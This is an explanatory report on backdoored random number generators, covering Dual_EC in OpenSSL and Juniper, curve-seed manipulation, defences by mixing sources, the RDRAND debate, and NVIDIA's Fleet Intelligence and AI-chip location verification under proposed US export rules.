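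The bug was in a safety check and could be fixed with one line of code. Certified generators must compare each block of output with the previous one to detect a stuck generator. On the first request there is no previous block, so the code generates one and stores it for comparison without outputting it. OpenSSL's code did this without advancing the generator's state, so in normal operation the check reported a stuck generator and shut it down.

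OpenSSL's Dual_EC code had passed the official tests several hundred times, counting repeat certifications and different platforms, because the tests ran in a special mode where the code worked. Marquess concluded that nobody had ever used OpenSSL's Dual_EC, though a company selling its own version of the module might have quietly fixed the bug that broke it outside test mode. He had included the generator, despite its dubious reputation, because a sponsor asked for everything in the standard. The testing laboratory confirmed to him that the NSA's points were compulsory.

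A similar failure six years earlier had worse consequences. OpenSSL (2007) disclosed that a coding error in a self-test had stopped an earlier certified module from seeding its generator. The module kept generating numbers from the values left over from the test, plus the date and time, so its output was far more predictable than it should have been. A patch existed, but customers who needed a certified module had to wait for its official approval. Duchovni (2007), in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*, thought such failures were to be expected because a laboratory can check a generator's answers only if they are predictable. Programmers therefore add a predictable mode, and the tests cover that mode and miss faults in the one customers use.

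### What certification covers

The certificates were issued under a programme based on FIPS 140-2, the American government's 2001 security standard for cryptographic modules. NIST scheduled the last FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026. Accredited laboratories test modules against requirements in 11 areas of design and implementation, which NIST's *CMVP FIPS 140-2 Standards and Documents* calls conformance testing. For an algorithm, much of this testing consists of giving the module fixed inputs and comparing its outputs with known correct answers.

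That should catch a programmer who has misread the standard, but it can fail even at this. Checkoway and colleagues found that Microsoft's certified code performed the final update that NIST had added to Dual_EC in 2007 and then discarded the result, so it effectively ran the 2006 version.

The test doesn't cover whether the standard itself is sound, so a module that correctly implemented Dual_EC with the NSA's points passed. Wikipedia's *FIPS 140* notes that the FIPS standard doesn't claim to guarantee that a conforming module is secure. But RSA and Juniper both cited NIST's approval when people asked why they had used the generator, and their customers had even less reason to check beyond the certificate.

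### Juniper's five changes

Juniper's NetScreen firewalls ran an operating system called ScreenOS and also provided virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links that carry an organisation's traffic across the public internet. Stephen Checkoway and another group of researchers later used dozens of ScreenOS firmware versions to reconstruct what had happened to it. They published the results in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016). Their shorter account, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, gives more of the history.

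Juniper added Dual_EC in version 6.2, released in October 2008, with a design that looked better than RSA's. It used its own Q instead of the NSA's, contrary to Kelsey's belief that nobody ever used different points. It also used Dual_EC only to seed a second generator, X9.31, whose output was supposed to go to the rest of the system. The trapdoor works on raw Dual_EC output, so masking that output with X9.31 should have made the trapdoor useless.

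The masking never ran. X9.31 produces eight bytes at a time, and a loop was supposed to call it until a counter reached 32. In version 6.2, the routine that fetched a new seed from Dual_EC used the same counter and left it at 32, so the loop ended before its first pass. That routine also left its raw Dual_EC output in the memory where other parts of the system collected their random numbers, so they received the output unmasked.

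Version 6.2 made five relevant changes at once:

- Dual_EC, with Juniper's Q, replaced the previous way of seeding X9.31.
- The system fetched a new seed on every request instead of every 10,000 requests.
- The loop counter and the output area became shared between the two routines.
- The random values that a firewall sends unencrypted when setting up a VPN grew from 20 bytes to 32.
- The firewall began preparing these public values in advance, usually before the secret ones.

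An eavesdropper who held the trapdoor number for Juniper's Q needed all of the first four changes. With only 20 bytes, for example, recovering the generator's state would have been infeasible, and the researchers know of no cryptographic benefit from sending more. Because of the fifth change, a recording of a single connection was often enough. To confirm this, the researchers bought a Juniper device, installed firmware containing a Q whose trapdoor number they knew, and decrypted VPN connections in three configurations from the recorded traffic alone.

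Five changes in one release that helped an attacker look suspicious. As far as anyone outside the company knows, Juniper's own engineers made them. Some have a possible innocent explanation. X9.31 needs an eight-byte seed and a 24-byte key, so a routine that produces 32 bytes at a time isn't strange, and sharing a counter by mistake is a common programming error. If the changes were meant to create a weakness, they are a good example of what Thomas and Francillon call a deniable backdoor. The firmware can't show whether they were deliberate, though Juniper's change records and internal emails might.

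### A new Q, and three years of silence

In 2012 somebody changed the x-coordinate of Q in Juniper's source code, along with the answer that the generator's self-test expected. Juniper shipped the changed code to customers in official releases that August and September. From then on, whoever knew the trapdoor number for the new Q, presumably the intruder, could read VPN traffic, and anyone who had known the number for the old Q no longer could.

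A second backdoor followed, a fixed password that gave administrator access. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* dates it to before an April 2013 release, but later press reports date it to 2014.

After the Snowden reports, Juniper published a notice saying that its customers were safe because ScreenOS used self-generated points and passed the output through X9.31. By then, neither was true of the firmware Juniper was shipping. Even the original Q would have protected customers only if nobody knew its trapdoor number, and Juniper has never shown how it generated that point.

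On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS. It released patches and warned that there was no way to detect whether anyone had used the VPN flaw, but gave few technical details. Outside researchers worked these out within days by comparing the patched firmware with the vulnerable versions. In the encryption code, almost the only changes were to Q and its test answers. X9.31 should have made the value of Q irrelevant, so the researchers looked for a fault in the masking. Willem Pinckaers found the shared counter, which several experienced researchers had missed even though they already suspected a bug in that routine.

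Green pointed out on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the patch restored Juniper's old Q. This locked out the intruder, but the masking was still bypassed, and anyone who had access through the old Q would have kept it. Juniper agreed to remove Dual_EC only after the press covered the researchers' results.

A laboratory had certified ScreenOS too. Its certificate named X9.31 as the generator, and the laboratory hadn't noticed that X9.31 never ran.

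### What investigators learned later

In June 2020 three senators and 13 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Juniper because the company had never publicly accounted for the incident, according to Wyden's office (*Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*). Juniper Networks (2020) replied that a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" was believed responsible and had gained the ability to change the source code. It added that Dual_EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. That may be true of the break-in itself, but the break-in was so valuable because Dual_EC was already in Juniper's code and already exposed, which the reply leaves out.

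Juniper also told Congress it had added the generator at the request of a customer it wouldn't name. According to SecurityWeek, Juniper said nobody involved in the decision still worked there.

Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) identified the customer as the Department of Defense, the NSA's parent agency. Its sources were a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees who had taken part in the decision or heard about it. They said the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to Dual_EC, and that Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor when they added it. The Pentagon declined to discuss the matter.

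This explains why Dual_EC was in ScreenOS, but not the four changes that came with it. It is also hard to reconcile with Juniper's choice of its own Q. If the Pentagon wanted the generator so that the NSA could eavesdrop, a Q whose trapdoor number the NSA didn't know would have defeated the purpose. Perhaps someone supplied Juniper's Q or shared its trapdoor number, or perhaps the Pentagon only wanted compliance with a federal standard. No published evidence shows which explanation is right.

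Bloomberg attributed the 2012 tampering to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation. China's foreign ministry objected to attribution without conclusive evidence. According to Bloomberg, Juniper noticed in 2012 that hackers had stolen ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer, but thought they were after trade secrets. It didn't realise that they soon returned, reached the server where Juniper prepared new releases, and altered the code there.

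NSA officials told Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018 that the agency had written a "lessons learned" report on the affair. The NSA later said it could not find the report. Three former intelligence officials told Reuters that the agency must now weigh the possible fallout before it seeks a backdoor, and arrange some kind of warning in case an adversary discovers and exploits it. The NSA would not confirm this, according to Schneier on Security's *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products* (2020).

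### What this means for firmware

An auditor who read Juniper's code and concluded that output passed through X9.31 would have been wrong, even though the X9.31 code was present and correct. Auditors of accelerator firmware therefore need to show that a safeguard in the source also runs in the shipped binary, in the configuration customers use. For random numbers, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* suggests tracing every byte of output back to an approved function and recording which parts of the code run. Such a record might have revealed that Juniper's X9.31 loop was not running. Clear code would also help, because a reader could understand each routine without knowing what every other routine does to its variables.

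The 2012 change also shows that someone other than the builder can take over a backdoor. Adding eavesdropping to a clean product normally requires large, conspicuous changes, but ScreenOS already contained the difficult parts. This danger doesn't depend on secrecy, so it also applies to declared mechanisms. If a chip accepts operating licences signed with a certain key, anyone who can replace that key in the official firmware can control the chip. A signature check on the firmware wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because Juniper's intruder altered the code before the company released it.

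The intruder changed only a few constants and updated the self-test's expected answer so that the device would still pass. No test of the output could have revealed the change, but comparing firmware versions could have. The releases from before and after the change were both available from August 2012, yet no outsider is known to have spotted the new Q until Juniper announced that something was wrong. Anyone who had spotted it would have seen only that one unexplained number had replaced another.

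## Which defences against a rigged random number generator hold up?

If Juniper had published a way to recompute its Q, a customer could have discovered in 2012 that the number in the firmware no longer matched. The standard method is to compute constants from a published derivation seed by a fixed rule. Auditing constants this way works only if the rule left the designer little room to choose. The alternative is to mix the suspect generator's output with output from other sources, which doesn't require the constants to be explained. At least one source must be sound, and the others must have no access to its output.

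### Constants that anyone can recompute

Designers usually derive constants with a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number of fixed length and is impractical to reverse. For Dual_EC, they could hash a derivation seed, treat the result as an x-coordinate, and solve the curve's equation for y. About half the time there is no solution, in which case they would add one to the seed and try again. The first point that works would be Q.

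A published seed is close to a complete defence against a designer who computes Q from a secret number. The designer would have to run the hash backwards to find a seed that produces exactly that point. Trying many seeds doesn't help, because each one gives a new point whose trapdoor number is also unknown. Someone who tried a billion seeds and compared the results with a billion points whose trapdoor numbers they knew would have less than a 1 in 10^58 chance of a match.

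The certification rule discouraged companies from using the appendix on alternative points in NIST's standard (now SP 800-90A). A company that used its own points also asked its customers to trust it instead of the NSA. Paterson (2017) pointed out that Juniper could have read its customers' VPN traffic until somebody replaced its Q. This assumes Juniper had kept the trapdoor number, a possibility that a published seed would have ruled out.

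### The lost sentences behind NIST's curves

P-256, the curve that Dual_EC usually runs on, does have a derivation seed, and so do NIST's other curves of the same type. These curves matter far more than Dual_EC did, because much of the web's security depends on them. Each has the equation y² = x³ − 3x + b, with its own prime and its own b. To check b, a reader hashes the seed with SHA-1, an older hash function. If the curve is large, the reader also hashes the next few numbers after the seed and joins the results. This gives a number c. If b²c leaves the same remainder as −27 when divided by the curve's prime, then b came from the seed. The check takes an instant, but it doesn't show where the seed came from.

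The number of seeds a designer can try matters a great deal for curves, unlike for Dual_EC's points. The fear is that a small share of all curves has a weakness only the designer knows about. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) quotes a complaint that M. Scott made in 1999, when NIST announced the curves. Scott argued that if one curve in a million were weak, the designer could generate a million seeds until one gave a weak curve. He asked of the designers, "Do they want to be distrusted?", and thought that using the digits of pi would have earned more trust.

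The seeds came from the NSA. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* gives a mostly second-hand account of their origin. Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who died in early 2023, generated them in 1997, apparently by hashing English sentences like "Jerry deserves a raise". He lost the exact wording when he changed computers. After the seeds became controversial, he tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none matched.

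Later that year Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, and 11 other contributors offered $12,288 for the phrases behind five of the seeds, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity. Half the money was for the first phrase and half for the complete set. The phrases probably include a counter, because only about one hash in several hundred gives a usable curve. The counter for P-256 has a 99% chance of being below 1,175. In *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty*, members of the Ethereum cryptocurrency community started a drive to enlarge the prize. In July 2026 Valsorda's page still listed the bounty as open, with no winner. SHA-1 hashes are very quick to compute, so nearly three years without an answer suggests that the wording was harder to guess than Solinas remembered, or that some detail of the story is wrong.

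Valsorda admits that recovering the sentences wouldn't completely settle the matter, since someone could have tried many sentences too. But he doesn't believe the curves are weak, because of an argument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes. The NSA would have needed to know in 1997 of a class of weak curves large enough to hit by trying seeds, and nobody in universities or industry has found such a class in 25 years. Even a one-in-a-billion weakness would affect about 2^226 of the curves that share P-256's prime. Nobody would find it by testing curves at random, though, so the argument depends on how thoroughly mathematicians have searched for a theory of weak curves. Valsorda also argues that a weak curve would be a poor backdoor for the NSA, because anyone who discovered the weakness could use it, whereas Dual_EC's backdoor requires a secret key.

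### How much freedom a sensible rule leaves

Bernstein and colleagues wrote their paper as mock advice to an attacker, and tested what a designer who knew of a secret weakness in some curves could get past the public. They had no such weakness, so they used a harmless marker in its place. They called a curve "weak" if its coefficient b, written in hexadecimal (the digits 0 to 9 and A to F), began with BADA55EC.

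One number in 2^32 begins that way, and roughly one curve in 2^15 passes the strictest ordinary security checks, so the search needed about 2^47 seeds, or 140 trillion. The search took 41 graphics cards less than seven hours for a curve with P-256's prime. Like NIST's curves, the result came with a seed and a hash that anyone could verify.

Scott's remedy was to use a number that nobody could have chosen, such as pi. The German consortium Brainpool took this approach, deriving its curves from the digits of e and its primes from those of pi. In a longer version of the study, *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), the team showed that the rest of the rule leaves plenty to choose. They put together alternatives that would each sound natural in a standard:

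- 17 constants, such as pi, e, √2 and cos(1), and in most cases their reciprocals
- about three ways of reading digits from a constant
- 10 variants of a modern hash function
- nine ways of attaching a counter
- 12 input formats
- eight ways of getting the curve's two coefficients from one seed

Multiplied together, these options give nearly a million procedures. The team ran them and looked for a curve with BADA55 somewhere in its first coefficient, which has a chance of about 1 in 2^17 for each curve. Several procedures produced one. The published example starts from cos(1), uses the newest hash standard at its highest security level, and counts upwards until it reaches a secure curve. It's simpler than Brainpool's rule, and nothing in it looks chosen to get a particular curve. With a few more options, the number of procedures would pass a billion.

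They also found that Brainpool's published procedure does not produce Brainpool's published curves, except at the largest size. A document published some years later gave a procedure that does. A derivation procedure protects users only if someone runs it and checks the result. The team found no sign that anyone had noticed the mismatch, which suggests that hardly anybody had tried to repeat the calculation.

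One defence is a more rigid rule, in which the designer drops the hash and takes the first curve that meets a list of stated criteria. But *How to manipulate curve standards* counts 294,912 combinations of criteria that would be easy to defend. Requiring the fastest curve that meets the security requirements cuts this to fewer than 960, because claims about speed can be tested. Curve25519, a popular alternative to P-256, is an example of such a curve. The researchers knew of no proposal that leaves only one curve.

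The number of choices determines how rare a weakness the designer can exploit. If a share ε of curves is weak and the designer can choose among N of them, *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) puts the chance that at least one is weak at 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For Scott's one-in-a-million weakness, that gives:

| How the designer picks the curve | Choices | Chance that at least one is weak |
|---|---|---|
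| Unexplained seed | As many as the designer can afford to compute | Close to 100% |
| Hashed digits of a natural constant | About a million in the team's test | About 65% |
| First curve that meets stated criteria | 294,912 | About 26% |
| Fastest curve that meets stated criteria | Fewer than 960 | Less than 0.1% |

Valsorda thinks rigidity is overrated, because reasonable people disagree about which design is best and can make a case for many different ones. The table partly supports him, but it also shows that a strict rule makes cheating much harder, though still possible.

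Public randomness keeps the designer from choosing the seed. A committee first publishes its complete rule, then takes the seed from a later event outside its control, such as a lottery draw. Trying a million variants of the rule beforehand doesn't help, because the seed doesn't exist yet. The committee must also name the draw in advance, or it could wait for one it likes.

### Why mixing works

Mixing doesn't require any account of where a constant came from. The simplest way to mix two bits is XOR (exclusive or), which gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Suppose an eavesdropper can predict the bit X perfectly, while Y is a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with X. Then:

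Pr[X xor Y = 0] = Pr[X = 0] × ½ + Pr[X = 1] × ½ = ½

The two probabilities for X always add up to 1, so the result is a fair coin toss. The same holds for strings of bits, because for any X and any result exactly one Y leads from one to the other, and a uniform Y takes every value with equal probability. An eavesdropper who knows X therefore learns nothing about the mixture.

Real sources are rarely perfect. Let X be 0 with probability ½ + a and Y be 0 with probability ½ + b, where a and b are the biases and the bits are still independent. They match if both are 0 or both are 1:

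Pr[X xor Y = 0] = (½ + a)(½ + b) + (½ − a)(½ − b) = ½ + 2ab

If the two sources have biases of 0.1 and 0.01, the mixture has a bias of 0.002. The sources give 0 in 60% and 51% of cases, and the mixture gives 0 in 50.2%. If X is stuck at 0, then a is ½ and the mixture has bias b, as it would without X. No bias can exceed ½ in size, so the mixture is never more biased than its less biased source.

All of this requires X and Y to be independent. If Y is a copy of X, the mixture is always 0, even though each source looks perfectly random on its own.

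### The quarrel over RDRAND

Since 2012 Intel's processors have had an instruction called RDRAND, which returns random numbers from a generator inside the chip. In *Randomness generation*, Bernstein and Lange (2014) quote David Johnston of Intel, who told programmers in 2012, "Just use the output of the RDRAND instruction wherever you need a random number." He thought they no longer needed software generators.

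After the Snowden reports this advice looked much less attractive. Nobody outside Intel could inspect the generator, and a programmer who followed Johnston would have no other source of randomness to fall back on. A mailing-list post, *Trojan hardware RDRAND*, passed on evidence that Linux had for a while let RDRAND override all the other inputs to its main random number service. In December 2013 developers of FreeBSD, another free operating system, said they could not trust the generators in chips from Intel and its smaller rival VIA, according to the headline of *'We cannot trust' Intel and Via's chip-based crypto, FreeBSD developers say*.

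The usual compromise was to keep RDRAND as one of several inputs and hash them together, on the theory that an extra source can't do any harm. Some participants in the same thread were not reassured, and one argued that a way to rig Linux's generator would be enormously valuable because so many servers run Linux.

Bernstein disputed the theory in *Entropy Attacks!* (cr.yp.to blog, 2014). An extra source that is merely poor does no harm, but a malicious one that can see the other sources might. With XOR, a source that sees Y before supplying X can choose X to produce any result. A hash makes this harder, because the source can't work backwards from a desired result. It can still try several values of X and submit the one that gives the best result, although each extra bit of control doubles the number of tries. The formula ½ + 2ab no longer applies, because X now depends on Y.

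*Malicious Entropy Attacks* (2014), a message to an internet standards list, noted that the scenario was hypothetical. In *Entropy Attacks!*, Kelsey (2014) suggested a simple precaution, which is to collect 256 bits from RDRAND before going to the other sources, so that RDRAND's output is fixed before it can observe any data from them. He added that this was probably pointless paranoia, because a user whose whole processor is malicious can't expect much security anyway.

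In his reply, Theodore Ts'o, who maintained Linux's generator, distinguished a malicious generator from a malicious processor (Ts'o, 2014, in *Entropy Attacks!*). He was willing to believe that Intel's generator might be rigged, because it is a self-contained component. He argued that making the rest of the processor spy on memory would require 10 to 100 times as many engineers to know about it, any one of whom could leak the secret. Ts'o gave no basis for those numbers, but the reasoning is plausible, and it means that an attacker who wants to defeat mixing needs a larger conspiracy, which is more likely to be exposed.

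The mixing also has to happen somewhere the user trusts. A server's owner could send an accelerator a fresh random number to mix with the one it generates, but if the accelerator's firmware does the mixing, the owner has to trust that firmware to use the owner's number. Juniper's customers similarly trusted ScreenOS to mask Dual_EC's output.

### What statistical tests cannot show

Statistical tests of the generator's output are a simpler defence, but they can't certify that a generator is sound. They catch broken generators by counting how often each bit or pattern occurs and looking for repetition.

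A chip could produce its "random" numbers by encrypting 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key and a good modern cipher such as AES. The output would pass every practical test, because a test that could distinguish it from true randomness would be a way of attacking the cipher. But anyone with the key could compute the whole sequence in advance, and testing the output would not reveal whether the maker had kept a copy. A hardware Trojan in the generator's circuits could have the same effect.

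An inspector who took such a chip apart might at least find the key, which has to be inside. Dual_EC is harder to catch because its trapdoor number isn't in the product. *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* (Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, 2015) defines a backdoored generator as one whose output is indistinguishable from random for everyone except the person with the trapdoor. It proves that such generators exist if and only if there is public-key encryption whose encrypted messages look random, which cryptographers already have. Gjøsteen found a small bias in Dual_EC in 2006, but this proof means that a generator could be rigged just as thoroughly without any bias.

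A backdoor of this type amounts to public-key encryption, which normally needs mathematics of the kind elliptic curves provide. Dodis and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why nobody has reported one in a deployed generator built only from hash functions and ordinary ciphers. According to NIST, all the algorithms that remain in SP 800-90A are built this way.

### Can a user repair a rigged generator?

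Sometimes a user can't replace a suspect generator because it is built into a chip or required by a standard. The obvious fix is to process its output before using it. Dodis and colleagues call this an immunizer, and found that whether it works depends on what the saboteur knows and when they know it.

No method of processing the generator's output is safe if the designer knows the exact method in advance. Hashing every output fails, even with a perfect hash, because the designer can build a generator whose hashed outputs still leak its secret state a little at a time. Throwing away part of the output as well doesn't help.

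Hashing does work if the user hashes each output together with a salt, a random value the user picks only after the designer has finished the generator. The salt can become public later. The main proof treats the hash as an ideal random function, and a second proof instead makes a strong assumption about real hash functions. A buyer could meet the timing condition on the salt if the generator is fixed permanently in silicon, but not if the maker can change the generator by a firmware update after learning the salt.

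A user who can keep a key secret can also run the generator's output through a strong keyed function. But that user could instead use the function to generate random numbers directly and ignore the suspect generator.

XORing every output with the same random string s doesn't fix a rigged generator, even if the user keeps s secret. The first two results are r₁ xor s and r₂ xor s. XORing them together cancels s and leaves r₁ xor r₂, so any hidden relationship that the designer built into successive outputs is still there. This doesn't contradict the proof that XOR works, because the proof applies only when Y is fresh and uniform each time.

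Later results are mostly discouraging. *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues, 2016) showed that generators can have stronger backdoors than Dodis and colleagues had envisaged. Some of its designs let the key-holder recover earlier outputs even if the generator has since taken in fresh entropy. Northeastern University's *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* summarises a paper that proves several simple repairs, including XOR, inadequate in the setting it considers.

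Dividing the work between suppliers is more promising, provided that one of them is honest. Dodis and colleagues describe an earlier scheme by Juels and Guajardo in which a trusted party adds private randomness while a device generates its keys, in a way that others can verify. The device's maker then no longer controls all the randomness in the key, but the scheme still needs someone to act as the trusted party.

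### The current standard, and a fault that mixing would have absorbed

NIST has since made mixing an official option. NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025) announced the final version of SP 800-90C, which completes the series that began with the Dual_EC standard. SP 800-90A specifies the algorithms. SP 800-90B covers the entropy sources that feed them and how to estimate the unpredictability those sources deliver. SafeLogic's *Introduction to the SP 800-90 Series Requirements on Random Number Generation* dates SP 800-90B to January 2018. SP 800-90C explains how to combine the algorithms with the entropy sources.

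One of its designs, RBG3(XOR), XORs the output of an approved algorithm with fresh output from one or more physical entropy sources. The algorithm still protects the result if the physical source degrades after a good start, and the physical source protects it if the algorithm turns out to be weak.

This design protects well against accidents but much less well against a dishonest maker. NIST requires all its parts to sit inside the same security boundary, so one company may well supply them all. NIST also counts two entropy sources as independent if their boundaries don't overlap, for instance because they are in separate modules. Two modules from the same manufacturer could pass this test, even though a manufacturer that wanted to rig one could rig both.

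Users may add their own randomness, and NIST calls this good practice. Sources without official validation can supply additional input, but they don't count towards the required entropy. This is an improvement on the certification rule for Dual_EC. The NIST document also thanks three employees of the NSA and three of Germany's information security agency by name, so this time the NSA's involvement is publicly acknowledged.

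A month after SP 800-90C came out, AMD disclosed a fault in its Zen 5 processors, which include server and desktop chips. Their RDSEED instruction supplies random values for seeding other generators and sets a flag to show whether it succeeded. The 16-bit and 32-bit versions returned 0 far too often and still reported success, while the 64-bit version worked properly. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-44990* (2025), an engineer at Meta found the fault and could reproduce it reliably by putting memory under heavy load. The first public report went to the Linux kernel's mailing list rather than to AMD.

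AMD suggested using the 64-bit version, hiding the instruction from software, or treating every 0 as a failure and retrying. It released fixes between late October and late December 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-68313* (2025) records that Linux added a check for processors that still lacked a fix. Nothing suggests that the fault was deliberate, but a program that relied only on the faulty versions could have built a key from zeros while the processor reported success.

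A program that XORed the same values with output from a second, sound source would have been safe, because XORing a string with 0 leaves it unchanged. It would have been just as safe if someone had planted the fault, or if the second source had failed and RDSEED had worked. As long as neither source has access to the other's output, the user needs only one sound source and doesn't have to know which one it is.

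## What reporting and control functions do AI chips already have, and what has been alleged?

Buyers can make up for a bad random number generator by adding a second source, but they have no similar remedy for a chip that reports its location or stops on command. They therefore need to know which functions a chip has. Almost every dispute on the subject centres on NVIDIA's chips. The company runs a reporting service for its data-centre GPUs and has begun to require some customers to use it. It denies that its chips contain backdoors or off-switches. China's internet regulator questioned the company about both in 2025 but published no technical evidence.

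### What a timed reply proves

In a timed location check, the server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. The number must be new each time, or someone could collect signatures in advance and replay them from a computer closer to the server.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. It has to travel both ways, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond the reply takes. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km if the signal went by fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, and the server can't detect which medium carried the reply, so the absolute limit for a 10-millisecond reply is 1,500 km.

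| Round trip | Limit if the signal used fibre | Absolute limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km |
| 140 ms | 14,000 km | Anywhere on Earth |

Suppose the server is in Singapore, about 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost large island. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Guangzhou, or from a chip near the server on a congested network. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one is poor evidence that it isn't. Each millisecond of signature computation or extra network delay adds 100 km to the fibre limit. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

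The reply locates the key, so the method works only while the key stays inside the chip. It also does not identify who is using the chip. A GPU in an approved Malaysian data centre would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it over the internet, which is why the US Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026.

NVIDIA has built optional software to verify where its chips are. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story from December 2025, says the company had demonstrated the feature privately but not yet released it. An NVIDIA official said that it would use the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers and would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. That may be accurate enough to identify the country.

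### Fleet Intelligence

The software became a service called Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as an opt-in tool for monitoring the health of GPU fleets, and wrote in the same post that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that the service was free and generally available.

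NVIDIA can offer location reports and still deny having tracking hardware because the reports come from software on the host server. The customer installs a program, called an agent, that runs on the server's ordinary processor. NVIDIA's *Architecture* explains that the agent finds the components it can monitor, reads their condition through NVIDIA's management software, and checks whether each is healthy. It makes the results available on the server and can save them to a file or send them to a remote service.

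In the agent's public code repository, NVIDIA (2026) lists what it monitors:

- the GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and error codes
- the server's processor, memory, disk and network use
- drivers, network links between machines, and software containers

The service also records host names, serial numbers and software versions. NVIDIA says it collects only machine readings and state data, and the list includes no customer models or training data. But a year of utilisation, power and network records would show when and how heavily a customer used its cluster, and might distinguish a long training run from day-to-day work.

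Customers see their data on a dashboard that NVIDIA hosts. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting. According to the *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, when a cloud company rents machines to tenants, both can see GPU error records, and the cloud company can set up alerts on its tenants' machines. Customers can also request an inventory report digitally signed by NVIDIA, so an export auditor could check that nobody had edited it. NVIDIA collects what it calls anonymous signals about faults from all installations to build models that predict failures. The rest of the data is also on NVIDIA's servers, so customers have to trust NVIDIA's controls on who else can read it.

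NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only and says the service can't change a GPU's configuration or operation. Customers can check much of this themselves, because the agent's source code is public under the Apache 2.0 licence and anyone running it can save its output to a local file to see what it would send. But installing the agent requires administrator rights on the server, so the read-only limit depends on the agent's own code, and a careful customer would have to review each new version.

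The public code doesn't include NVIDIA's cloud service or the GPU's firmware, and installation requires a monitoring package that NVIDIA labels proprietary. An audit of the agent can therefore show what the agent sends, but not whether anything else in the machine is sending data.

A customer can stop the reporting by unenrolling a machine, which deletes the agent's credentials and the addresses it reports to. NVIDIA lists no effect on the GPU. As documented, Fleet Intelligence has a reporting function but no control function.

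### How far to trust the reported location

The release notes mention two location fields, one for each machine and one for each "compute zone", a group of machines at one site. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, the operator names the compute zone when enrolling a machine, so that field is reliable only if the operator is honest. The release notes don't explain how the service determines each machine's location. If it uses timed replies, as the official described in 2025, it could expose a false label. A location taken from the operator's entry or the server's internet address would be much weaker evidence.

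Fleet Intelligence can collect signed evidence of a GPU's identity and firmware only from NVIDIA's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It also covers the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without that evidence. A report that a certain Hopper chip is in a certain building therefore depends on software running on a server that the building's operator controls. This is a serious problem for an export inspector who suspects the customer, though it hardly matters to a customer looking for overheating chips.

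On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPU capacity. The checks are for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. NVIDIA said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the millions it has sold. The company will also keep sending people to check customers' sites after delivery, so it evidently doesn't consider the software sufficient.

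The announcement came a day before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. Bloomberg described the overhaul as a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*). Some customers may welcome the overhaul. An executive at a server supplier with a base in Malaysia told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his company would gladly promise to install the tool if that helped it get approval for GPUs.

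### What the Chip Security Act would require

The U.S. Congress may soon require some form of verification. The *Chip Security Act*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". This definition is broad enough to cover both a change to the silicon and a padlock.

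The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would require the Commerce Department, within a year of the act becoming law, to make exported chips have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. This duty would apply only as far as practicable, and only to techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law. The bill gives examples, and the department would choose between them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the first, "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. Others include statements by companies and location pings.

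The government could therefore meet the requirement with site visits alone, without adding any function to a chip. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the owner can move chips in or out before a periodic visit if it knows when the inspectors are coming, so the visits should be random or at very short notice.

Because the definition is so broad, a foreign buyer can learn little about what is in a chip's hardware from its compliance with the act. One compliant chip could have a built-in location check, while another could have no such check and be covered only by an inspector's written record.

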